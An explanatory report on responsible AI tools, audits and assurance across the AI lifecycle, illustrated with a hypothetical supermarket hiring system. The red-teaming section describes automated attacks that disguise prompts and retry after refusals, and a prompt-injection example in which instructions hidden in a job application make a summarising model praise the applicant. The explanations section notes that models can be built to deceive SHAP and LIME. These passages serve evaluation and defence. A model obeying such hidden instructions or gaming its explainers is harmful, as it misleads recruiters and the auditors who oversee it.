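# Responsible AI tools and end-to-end assurance frameworks: lifecycle coverage and validation

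## The AI lifecycle, responsible AI tools, audits and assurance

Responsible AI tools help people find, assess or reduce ethical and social problems in an AI system. Some are software, such as AI Fairness 360, which engineers use to measure and reduce bias in data and models. Others are documents. A datasheet records how someone gathered a dataset and what it is fit for, and a model card sets out a trained model's intended use and known limits. There are also checklists, impact assessments and written audit procedures. End-to-end assurance frameworks aim to examine a system's whole life, from the decision to build it through to its daily use, and to report the result to the people who rely on it.

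End-to-end frameworks are needed because most responsible AI tools cover only a small part of the work. An organisation can document its data, run a fairness test and publish a model card, and still not know whether it should have built the system or what the system does once staff start to use it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a large private firm that built a tool for tagging business documents. Its leaders wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, but there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible, and nobody had properly consulted the employees it was supposed to support. One of the designers called it "building something that no one was asking for". The employees received the tool badly, and the firm never deployed it. A datasheet or a fairness metric could not have caught this mistake,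 because the firm made it before there was any data or model to examine.

Problems late in a project are just as easy to miss. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, point out that meeting one technical definition of fairness during testing does not guarantee fairness in use. They worry that people will misuse tools that nobody has checked and draw a "false sense of assurance" from them. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, compare an AI system that passes ordinary engineering checks but fails its makers' declared ethical standards to a power plant that produces electricity consistently but pollutes.

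### Tools, principles and frameworks

A principle states an aim, such as treating job applicants fairly. A high-level framework arranges such aims into general guidance and strategy. For Kuehnert and colleagues, a framework deals with the "what" and the "why", while a tool deals with the "how". A tool is a set of questions, a template or a piece of code that someone can apply. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, with principles for the "what" and "tools for trustworthy AI" for the "how".

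To sort hundreds of papers, Kuehnert and colleagues counted an item as a tool only if it had an explicit method and made clear which people or which part of a project it was for. They excluded general advice, such as "organizations should consider fairness", and anything so narrow that it suited only one type of model at one stage.

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a practical tool or high-level guidance. Their survey classes the US Government Accountability Office's Accountability Framework as a tool because it consists of questions and procedures for auditors. The "assurance framework" that Kim and colleagues propose is equally practical because it contains interview questions, a grading rubric and a template for the final report. The literature therefore uses "framework" in two senses. From here on, a high-level framework is guidance on the "what" and "why", such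 as the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. An end-to-end framework is a procedure for assessing a system at every stage of its life and across all the roles involved.

### The nine stages

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from deciding to build a system to monitoring it in use. Authors divide it differently; Kuehnert and colleagues use nine stages. A hypothetical supermarket chain illustrates these stages. It receives 60,000 applications a year for shop jobs and wants software to rank the applicants.

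| Stage | What people do | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Establish the problem, the business and policy requirements, and whether AI would improve on current practice | Half of new staff leave within six months. Is poor selection the cause, or the shift rota? |
| Problem formulation | Turn those needs into technical choices | The team decides that a "good hire" is someone who stays a year, and plans a score for recruiters to see |
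| Data collection | Choose, gather, label and link data | The chain pulls ten years of applications and staff records |
| Data processing | Clean and standardise the data, and build the variables for the model | An engineer turns each work history into a count of months without a job |
| Statistical modelling | Choose the type of model, what it optimises and how to pick the best version | The team compares a simple regression with a neural network |
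| Testing | Check that the code works and copes with varied input | Does an application with a foreign address crash the system? |
| Validation | Judge whether performance meets the thresholds for deployment, including fairness and legal ones | Do older applicants score lower than younger ones with similar records? |
| Deployment | Fit the model into the larger decision process | Recruiters receive the scores, and some stop reading the forms near the bottom |
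| Monitoring | Record the system's behaviour over time and respond to it | The chain opens warehouses, the applicants change, and the scores predict less well |

Early choices limit what anyone can fix later. If staff leave because of the rota, no ranking will help the chain, however accurate or fair it is. The chain's staff records also can't show how long the applicants it rejected would have stayed. And an engineer could easily include a count of months without a job without noticing that it will mark down people who took time off to care for a child or recover from an illness.

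Testing and validation are the two stages readers are most likely to confuse. Testing checks whether the system works as its builders intended, while validation checks whether it is good enough to deploy. A system that never crashes can still fail validation because it gives older applicants lower scores for no good reason. Kim and colleagues merge the two into one stage. Researchers also use "validation" to mean gathering evidence that a tool or framework is itself sound, usable and effective, which is separate from the validation stage of a project.

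Real projects do not go through the table's stages in order. The supermarket's team might find at validation that "stays a year" was a bad definition of a good hire, and go back to problem formulation. Deployment and monitoring often overlap, as Kuehnert and colleagues concede about their own scheme. Kim and colleagues interviewed people about two real systems, and the interviewees found the stages a useful breakdown but said that development blends them or returns to earlier ones.

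### The six roles

Kuehnert and colleagues sort the people around a system into six roles, adapted from a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST. At the supermarket, the leaders are the executives who want the system and set the policies it must follow. Designers turn the executives' complaint about staff turnover into a technical task and consider how recruiters will work with the result. They could include a product manager, an employment-law specialist and an interface designer. Developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers try out the model beyond its training and test data, run a pilot and connect the software to the chain's existing systems. Deployers also include auditors and impact assessors.

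The end-users are the recruiters, since the scheme defines an end-user as someone who uses the system's output to pursue an organisation's goal. Applicants, who may never see a score, belong instead to the impacted communities. This role covers everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, and those who speak for them, such as a trade union or a disability charity. A tool that helps recruiters understand a score serves end-users but does little for an applicant whom the chain has rejected.

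One person may hold several roles. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and three of them were designer, developer and deployer at once. By the definitions above, these three were responsible for checking the model beyond its test data and had also helped to build it.

Nine stages and six roles give 54 combinations. A tool's coverage is the set of stages and roles it addresses, which may not include the stage at which people use it. A recruiter might read a model card after launch, but Kuehnert and colleagues file model cards under statistical modelling because the cards document that work. Coverage is very uneven across the combinations, and tools serve developers and the technical middle stages far better than other roles and stages.

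### First, second and third parties

Who carries out an assessment affects how far others can trust it. The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses something it provides. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the thing being assessed, as a prospective buyer does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the thing.

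If the supermarket's own data team reviews the hiring system, the review is a first-party activity. It is still first-party if a consultant does the work under the provider's control. Another retailer that examines the software before licensing it is a second party. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and some regulators as second parties because they represent users' interests.

Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include someone from another department of the same company. From here on, "third party" means an assessor outside the organisations that build, sell or use the system. The provider may still pay the assessor. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another party's control or authority, and treat freedom from conflicts of interest separately, as impartiality.

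Raji and colleagues note that external auditors can often see only a model's outputs, because companies protect their training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can access both, but they work for the company they are assessing.

### Process and outcome

An assessor can examine the process behind a system or its outcomes. Process covers how a team designed, built and deployed the system, including whom they consulted, which alternatives they considered and who signed off. Outcomes are the resulting data, model, performance and effects. For the hiring system, minutes of a meeting where recruiters argued over the definition of a good hire are evidence of process, while the rate at which the system ranks older applicants near the bottom is an outcome.

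Assessing process can't replace assessing outcomes, or the reverse, because a careful team can produce a poor model and a careless team can produce a good one by luck, at least until the applicants change. Kim and colleagues want assessors to examine both. They accept that their framework does not establish that good process causes good outcomes, and rely on the common and seemingly reasonable assumption that the way people design and govern a system shapes its later behaviour. One expert they interviewed said that people in the field fight over whether assurance should examine process or outcomes.

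### "Audit" and "assurance"

Some of that disagreement is about terminology. Kim and colleagues distinguish audits from assurance in three ways. They say audits focus on a system's outcomes, happen mainly after deployment and are more punitive, because they determine what is wrong and where the system breaks the rules. Assurance covers process as well as outcomes, continues throughout the lifecycle and is constructive, because the assessor works with the organisation to reduce the risks. But they also count audits as one major element of assurance, so even in their account the two are not really rivals.

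None of the three contrasts holds for the audit that Raji and colleagues designed. Company employees carry it out during development and before launch. They interview engineers, review the project's documents and test the model, and their findings can help the company fix a product or abandon it. Raji and colleagues quote a definition from the engineering body IEEE in which an audit evaluates "software products and processes". ISO/IEC likewise include management systems, processes, products and services among the things that can be audited.

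*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties audit the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These audits would be ongoing and would cover a company's practices as a whole, including systems it uses only internally. The paper treats assurance as what an audit provides, and its "AI Assurance Levels" grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

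Kim and colleagues say they borrow their distinction from business accounting, where, by their account, an audit verifies a company's statements and assurance examines the processes behind them. The accountants' own texts instead treat an audit as a type of assurance engagement. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' copy of an international text, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gives a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in how something measures up against criteria. An audit is an assurance engagement that deals with historical financial information and offers the higher of two levels of assurance. The English institute of chartered accountants, ICAEW, similarly lists audits of financial statements among assurance engagements. In these texts, audits differ from other assurance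 engagements in subject matter and depth, not in timing or tone.

UK policy treats auditing as one kind of assurance, as accountancy does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and lists bias audits and compliance audits among assurance techniques. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes auditing as a possible specialism within a wider assurance profession, and says that developers and deployers, as well as third parties, can conduct assurance.

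Kim and colleagues' contrast between "assurance" and "audit" is best taken as a proposal about attitude, and they are fairly open about this. They chose "assurance" because it suggests voluntary improvement, and they acknowledge that others use "audit" for much the same activity. The contrast also has some basis in practice, since many outside audits of AI have tested the outputs of systems already in use, partly because outsiders had access to nothing else. But limited access is a poor reason to define "audit" so narrowly.

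From here on, AI assurance means evaluating whether an AI system has the properties expected of it and communicating the result to those who rely on it. An audit is an independent evaluation against stated criteria and is one way to provide assurance. It may take place before or after launch and may examine process, outcome or both. An internal audit, like the one Raji and colleagues describe, is still a first-party assessment and is independent, at most, of the team that builds the product.

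## How tools for a single stage work and what they leave unchecked

The supermarket chain with 60,000 job applications could find a tool for nearly every stage of its hiring project. Each tool takes in information and produces a document or a number. That result can be sound and still be weak evidence about the hiring process as a whole, because it depends on choices people made earlier and doesn't reflect what they do next.

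### Impact assessments and community juries

A team carries out an impact assessment before there is anything to test. It describes the planned system and answers questions about whom the system will affect, how serious and reversible its decisions are, and what data it needs. Canada's federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment converts such answers into a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines the safeguards a department must adopt. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum survey of governance tools from around the world, includes the Canadian tool among scoring systems based on self-assessment. It warns that scores look simple to interpret but often aren't.

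The assessment depends on what the people writing it know. If nobody on the chain's team has thought about applicants who left work to care for a relative, the team may overlook them when answering a question about "affected groups". A community jury can help fill that gap. In Microsoft's version, the product team presents its plans to people the system would affect, a neutral moderator runs the discussion, and the jurors question the team and propose changes. Former applicants might well ask about gaps in a work history, or why the chain isn't fixing the shift rota instead. But the jurors only judge a plan, and the team may go on to build something different. The team also doesn't have to follow the jury's advice.

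Tools for this early work are fairly scarce. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools, interviewed 35 practitioners, and found far fewer tools for discovering harms than for evaluating systems.

### Datasheets for datasets

To write a datasheet, the people who assembled a dataset answer a standard list of questions about why they created it, what each record represents, who is missing, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what nobody should use it for. The chain's most useful answer would be that it knows how long people stayed only for the applicants it hired. A hurried author might leave that out, and the template provides no way to check the answers against the data.

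*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Karen Boyd in which datasheets helped engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, though, Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out that resources designed to suit every use can lack the specificity people need to apply them.

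A datasheet also covers only the dataset. If an engineer later uses each work history to count months without a job, the datasheet's author may never have considered that new variable.

### Fairness toolkits

IBM created AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), and Microsoft started Fairlearn, which a volunteer community later took over. Both are free software libraries that compare a model's results across groups and offer algorithms for reducing the differences. In 2022, Deng and colleagues counted more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms in AIF360. IBM advised using it only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with clearly defined protected attributes.

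Suppose the chain's applicants fall into two groups, A and B, with 30,000 people in each. The hiring screen recommends 12,000 people from group A, or 40%, and 9,000 from group B, or 30%. An engineer gives Fairlearn the recommendations, the group labels and the outcomes in the records. To calculate the "demographic parity ratio", the software divides the lowest selection rate by the highest:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

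Equal rates would give a ratio of 1, but this metric doesn't use the true outcomes. Fairlearn's own guide, *Common fairness metrics*, gives a borrowed example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company would get a perfect ratio, and the carelessly chosen group would later appear to perform worse.

Another metric, equalized odds, does use the outcomes. It requires the model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. At the supermarket, the team would compare the groups on how often the screen recommends people who would stay a year and how often it recommends people who would not. But this relies on "stayed a year" being a fair label. If managers gave group B the worst shifts, the label already reflects that unfair treatment, and a model could satisfy equalized odds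 while reproducing it. The software can compute either metric, but it can't determine which one suits the case.

The mitigation algorithms change the training data, the training process or the finished scores. Changing the scores can be as simple as lowering the cut-off for group B until the rates converge. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, note that giving groups different thresholds is itself direct discrimination. US law has barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, so a toolkit can produce a fix that an employer cannot legally use.

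So the chain's team instead removes one variable, the number of months without a job, after finding that it lowers the scores of many group B applicants. The team then retrains the model. The screen now recommends 40% of group A and 36% of group B, which raises the ratio to 0.90.

The two toolkits are no longer equally active. piwheels' *fairlearn* page, part of an index of Python packages, shows Fairlearn releases in October 2025 and June 2026. Both were modest. The earlier one, according to Fairlearn, added a method that dates from 2013, and Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes list mostly maintenance changes. Development of AIF360 has nearly stopped. In February 2025, RepositoryStats, which tracks software projects, showed that AIF360's latest release was from April 2024. In June 2026, a similar tracker, Ecosyste.ms, showed no update to the code for over a year.

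### The four-fifths rule

Many people would say the chain's screen failed at 0.75 and passes at 0.90, because the usual threshold is 0.80. That threshold comes from 1978 US federal employment guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths figure to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for it, only a recollection that the drafters compromised between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. The rule gave officials without statistical training a quick way to decide which employers to examine more closely. At the time, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. In their own guidance, the agencies described the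 rule as a practical device "not intended as a legal definition".

The ratio also ignores sample size. If ten people from each group apply and the screen recommends four from A and three from B, the ratio is 0.75, and the screen fails because of one person. With 30,000 in each group, the gap between 40% and 36% is about ten standard errors wide, so chance could hardly explain it, yet the screen passes. US courts give more weight to significance tests for this reason, and Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which meeting the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence. Failing the rule doesn't settle a case either, since an employer can still argue that the practice is a business necessity. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the rule a crude test that often flags too much or too little.

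Software nonetheless applies the rule well beyond its original use. Documentation from Fiddler, a company that sells model-monitoring software, works through an example with the same 0.75 figure and describes disparate impact as "the only legal metric available". Fairlearn provides the calculation but warns that applying the threshold "is wrong in many scenarios" and may give people an unjustified sense of legal safety. Kaye and Dixon call this kind of use "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for a condition it wasn't approved to treat.

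The rule's legal footing has weakened further. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the agency had issued no final rule when that article appeared. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

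### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners use Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. They explained their reasoning aloud as they worked on a model to help Portuguese schools decide which pupils needed tutoring.

Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered whether other features might act as proxies. In the supermarket's case, deleting sex would still have left the months without a job in the data as a possible proxy for it.

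The toolkits also influenced how people defined the problem. Of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to yes-or-no predictions when they saw that the software supported those better. Most then copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a metric or sensitive feature. They had about an hour and no colleagues to consult, so the study conditions may explain some of this behavior. But participants said they would take similar shortcuts at work, and 14 of 24 respondents to an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest available solution.

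Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom already knew one of the toolkits. The other ten worked on a hospital readmissions problem, had a tutorial on one toolkit and then worked on a similar problem. Before the tutorial, they rarely raised fairness unprompted. Afterwards, they discussed unfair outputs and weighed metrics against each other. The toolkits did not visibly help or hinder their thinking about other questions of harm, such as whether the model should exist.

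Twelve of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically, for instance by running every metric without asking what it meant. They included six of the 10 newcomers but only two of the 11 most experienced participants. One participant complained that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". Every newcomer also spent two hours answering an interviewer's questions about harm, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. One said the discussion had changed their views more than the toolkit had. The study is better evidence that people can use these tools uncritically than that the tools improve judgement.

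Newer work doesn't change the picture much. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) found no common standard in how developers think about harms or deal with them. That study also rests on 30 interviews and shares two authors with the earlier one, so it is safer not to count it as independent confirmation. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed software practitioners about why they adopt fairness toolkits and received 181 responses to the main questionnaire. The main drivers were habit and the expectation that the toolkit would perform well. That expectation can be wrong, and people who use a toolkit out of habit may not question its results.

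### Explanation methods

SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose the chain's original model used only two facts about an applicant, a long gap in employment and some shop experience. With neither fact, the model's average score is 50. The gap alone gives 44, the experience alone gives 53, and both together give 45. Adding the gap first lowers the score by six points, and adding it after the experience lowers it by eight, so SHAP assigns the gap the average, −7. The same procedure gives the experience +2. The two contributions add up to −5, the difference between this applicant's 45 and the average of 50. With dozens of inputs there are too many orderings to try, so the software usually approximates or uses shortcuts.

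LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

Either method could have shown the team that employment gaps were lowering scores, but not whether a gap makes someone more likely to leave, because the calculation involves only the model. Explanations can also mislead about the model itself. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built deliberately biased models that got innocent-looking explanations from both methods, because the models behaved differently on the artificial inputs that the methods generate.

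*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a review of AI ethics toolkits, lists data scientists as LIME's audience, so a rejected applicant is unlikely to see its output. Kuehnert and colleagues describe LIME, SHAP and the four-fifths rule as very concrete tools whose narrow focus has worried researchers.

### Model cards

A model card describes a model's intended use, its known limits, the data developers tested it on and its performance for different groups. The chain's card could accurately list the ratio of 0.90 and include advice that recruiters read every form whatever the score, but it wouldn't show whether they follow that advice. The card also describes only one version of the model, so retraining the model can make the card inaccurate unless someone updates it.

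### Test suites and red-teaming tools

Generative models produce open-ended text, so testers have no fixed list of right answers to check it against. They run large sets of standard prompts and also attack the model (red-teaming).

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source tool for automating such attacks. The tester chooses a target and an objective. PyRIT sends prompts, can translate or encode them to disguise them, and can use a second model to write a new attempt after each refusal. A scorer, often another model, judges whether the attack worked, and PyRIT stores the exchanges. Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines red-teaming with benchmarks. A tester connects a model, picks sets of test prompts with their scoring methods, and gets a report.

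Suppose the chain uses a language model to summarise application forms for recruiters. A red team could hide instructions in a form telling the model to praise the applicant. If 300 such attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule puts the true success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But 1% of 60,000 forms is still 600. The figure also holds only for attacks like those tested, not cleverer ones, and only if the scorer judged them correctly. The test does not check whether recruiters stop reading the forms because the summaries are so convenient.

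### Monitoring for drift

Once a model is in use, monitoring software compares new data with the training data. A common measure of the difference is the population stability index. The software sorts values into bins and adds up (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*) across them, where *p* is a bin's share of the training data and *q* is its share of the new data. If 60% of past applicants had shop experience but only 40% do after the chain opens its warehouses, the index is 0.16, which by a common rule of thumb is a moderate shift worth investigating.

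The choice of bins affects the index. Fiddler's *Release 26.9 Notes* (2026) describe a new option for customers to set their own bins instead of using ten equal ones. More importantly, the index measures change in the data, and a model can get worse even when the data stays the same. To check the model directly, the chain has to wait a year to see whether the people the model recommended stay that long.

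### From recommendation to invitation

After the mitigation, the hiring screen has a ratio of 0.90 and goes into use. Recruiters invite only recommended applicants to interview, but they read the full application forms, which still show the gaps in employment. They invite 90% of the recommended applicants from group A and 70% of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
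| Recommended before mitigation | 12,000 (40%) | 9,000 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Recommended after mitigation | 12,000 (40%) | 10,800 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Share of those recommended whom recruiters invite | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Invited, as a share of all applicants | 10,800 (36%) | 7,560 (25.2%) | 0.70 |

The hiring process still fails the four-fifths rule even though the test of the model was correct, and it does slightly worse than the original model did in testing. The mitigation helped, since with the same recruiters and the old model, only 21% of group B would have received an invitation, for a ratio of 0.58.

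The final ratio is the model's ratio multiplied by the recruiters' ratio, so further testing of the model alone could not have revealed it. To reach 0.80 here, the recruiters would have to invite 80% of the recommended applicants from group B. Two steps that each score 0.85 would both pass on their own but together give 0.72.

The other tools would have missed it too. The datasheet and the model card could be accurate. SHAP would correctly show that employment gaps no longer affect the score. A drift monitor would detect no drift if the applicants and scores stayed the same, because the unequal treatment happens after scoring.

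Evidence from one stage therefore doesn't carry over to the next unless someone checks how the two connect. In this case the check is easy to do by matching the screen's recommendations to the recruiters' decisions and comparing the groups again. But the data team may hold one set of records and the personnel department the other, so someone has to be responsible for combining them. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools such as AIF360, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

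## Which lifecycle stages and which people the tools leave out

In the supermarket example, no tool covered the step between the model's recommendation and the recruiter's invitation. Several research teams have tried to find out how common such gaps are by collecting responsible AI tools, labeling each one with the stages or roles it addresses, and counting the tools in each category.

The method dates back to at least 2020, when Jessica Morley and colleagues sorted tools by lifecycle stage and ethical principle, as Kuehnert and colleagues recount. That survey covered only tools for developers, so it couldn't show which other people had none. In 2022 Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman labelled 39 tools and frameworks by the stage at which people should use them, who applies them and who uses the results. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Richmond Wong and colleagues instead read the documentation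 of 27 AI ethics toolkits. According to Ojewale and colleagues, they found that the toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and don't deal with power or institutional obstacles.

### Counting tools by stage and role

Kuehnert and colleagues did the most detailed count of tools by both lifecycle stage and role. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "responsible AI auditing" and "AI assurance", and repeated each search with "machine learning" in place of "AI". They kept the top 100 results for each phrase, which came to 1,313 unique papers. They also added the tools they found in five earlier reviews, including those by Morley, by Ayling and Chapman, and by Ojewale.

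Many of the papers were about something else, such as using AI to audit company accounts, and removing them left 416. The researchers then dropped everything that didn't meet their definition of a tool, along with anything meant for governments and policymakers, which left 226 tools.

Labelling involves judgement, so two of the researchers first labelled a small subset independently. They compared their labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for lucky agreement:

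α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two labellers scored 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If random labelling would produce disagreement 40% of the time, a score of 0.883 would mean that they disagreed about 5% of the time. These are good scores, since researchers who use this measure commonly want at least 0.8. But the two then divided up the remaining tools and labelled them individually, and high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

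Some of the published labels look wrong. The paper's table of example tools describes PyRIT, a red-teaming tool, as tracking AI practices across the lifecycle. It twice lists a validation tool that is actually one of the five reviews the researchers searched for tools. The text assigns model cards to statistical modelling, but the table puts them under problem formulation, data processing and validation. A few errors like these could easily leave the broad pattern unchanged, but they would undermine a claim about a single combination of stage and role.

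### The stages with the fewest tools

Kuehnert and colleagues' percentages cover only 82 of the 226 tools, the ones whose creators reported some check of usability or effectiveness, which could be as slight as a hypothetical case study. The numbers of tools below are calculated from those percentages.

| Stage | Tools that address it | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 14 | 17.1% |
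| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

The tools here address an average of 3.6 of the nine stages. Counting only these 82 tools may slightly overstate coverage of the middle of the lifecycle. The researchers accepted a test of a tool's code as a form of validation, and a software library is easier to test than a procedure for deciding whether to build something. But they describe a similar imbalance across the full collection.

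Kuehnert and colleagues call the first two stages, value proposition and problem formulation, neglected, but their figures show more tools for problem formulation than for deployment or monitoring. Value proposition is the bigger gap of the two. The supermarket could find help with defining a "good hire", but it would have more trouble finding a tool that made it consider whether the real problem might be the shift rota rather than hiring.

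RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop with government, industry and research projects, also observes that toolkits usually cover how to deliver an AI system and rarely whether to use AI. One exception is a set of cards on 16 aspects of responsible innovation, which delivery managers at the technology company Kainos tried with their teams. The cards prompted people to ask whether AI was the right tool for a particular use, but they took extra time, and there was some uncertainty about how clients would react.

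At the other end of the lifecycle, Kuehnert and colleagues point to a study of a child abuse hotline where staff made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. Senior call workers were more likely to pass a report on for investigation. The supermarket's recruiters are hypothetical, but this study documents variation that testing the model alone can't reveal.

Only three of the 82 tools address both value proposition and monitoring, at the two ends of the lifecycle. The shortage of tools at each end is enough to explain so small an overlap, which therefore doesn't suggest that tool makers avoided combining the two. If addressing one stage had no bearing on addressing the other, the expected number would be 14 × 22 / 82, or about 3.8. Two of the three tools, the US Government Accountability Office's framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover all nine stages.

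### The people with the fewest tools

Coverage varies more between roles than between lifecycle stages. Of the 82 tools, 64 (78.0%) address developers and 44 (53.7%) address designers. Only 15 (18.3%) address leaders, nine (11.0%) address end-users and eight (9.8%) address impacted communities. Even if several tools were mislabelled, far more would still address developers than any other role.

Some combinations of lifecycle stage and stakeholder group have almost no tools. No validated tool is designed for end-users at the value proposition stage, so the supermarket's recruiters would have none to help them say whether they wanted a ranking system. One tool, Microsoft's community jury, is designed for impacted communities at that stage.

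Few tools serve impacted communities, and many of those deal with monitoring. One helps people detect whether a developer trained a text-generation model on their writing. Another is a browser extension that lets people see who might be targeting them with political advertisements. Kuehnert and colleagues object that such tools help only after the harm has happened. For example, a rejected applicant who discovers that a gap in employment lowered her score can complain, but by then someone else has the job. Her complaint might still help next year's applicants, but these tools give her no say in the system's design.

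Even the 9.8% figure may be too high, because it includes tools that name impacted communities as an intended audience whether or not they help them much. Model cards, for example, were intended partly for affected people, but Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research which found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms that may matter more to those communities.

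### The steps of an audit

Ojewale and colleagues instead grouped tools by the step of an audit at which someone would use them, and included tools for outsiders such as journalists and campaigners. They started in August 2022 with 148 tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports and similar sources. They then searched for more tools in the categories where they had found few, and had 390 by September 2023.

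| Step of the audit | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | A public database of AI incidents |
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | Statements of principle, checklists, model cards |
| Getting access through the company | 12 | An interface that lets outsiders query a model |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Software that simulates users and records what a website shows them |
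| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 |
| Communicating results | 2 | A tool for visualising datasets |
| Advocacy | 13 | An app that helps gig workers avoid bad job offers |

These counts come from the paper's text. Its summary table gives higher figures for most steps, including 194 for standards and 126 for performance. The text's counts fit the paper's other statistics better. For example, the paper reports that for-profit organisations built 75.0% of the access tools, which is nine of the 12 counted in the text but not a whole number of the 13 in the table. Both sets of counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to more than one step.

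On either set of figures, tools for standards and performance outnumber those for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy by about five to one. But the 184 standards tools include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, most of which Kuehnert and colleagues would have rejected as too general, and 41 checklists and other self-assessments. Only six of the 184 help affected groups take part in setting the standards. Only two performance tools are specifically for qualitative analysis.

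Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, most of them in North America and many from the researchers' own professional networks. One auditor at a civil society group wanted guidance on the parts of an audit that aren't about fairness. Others spent much of their time obtaining and interpreting data, and the survey found no tools designed to help auditors manage or process it. A journalist described building a new scraper for almost every investigation and then struggling to keep it working.

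More tools would not solve all of these problems. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that lets volunteers donate data about the adverts they see. The researchers had a suitable tool, so counting tools would show this step as covered, but they also needed protection from the company they were studying.

The imbalance may reflect who builds the tools. In the survey, large companies built a disproportionate share of the most popular tools for analysing performance, while non-profits contributed especially to tools for discovering harms and collecting data. For-profit organisations built only 19% of the tools for independent data collection. Companies that build AI systems mostly make tools for building and measuring them, and have less reason to make tools that help outsiders investigate them.

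The two surveys reach similar conclusions, but they aren't independent, because Kuehnert and colleagues included the tools that Ojewale's team had collected. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports a similar imbalance from 35 interviews and over 400 tools, but it looks like an updated version of the Ojewale study, so it adds little independent support. It also reports that evaluation tools often work in only one language and ignore the context in which people use a model. A step with 116 tools may therefore still offer little to a supermarket whose applicants fill in forms in several languages.

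### High-level guidance has different gaps

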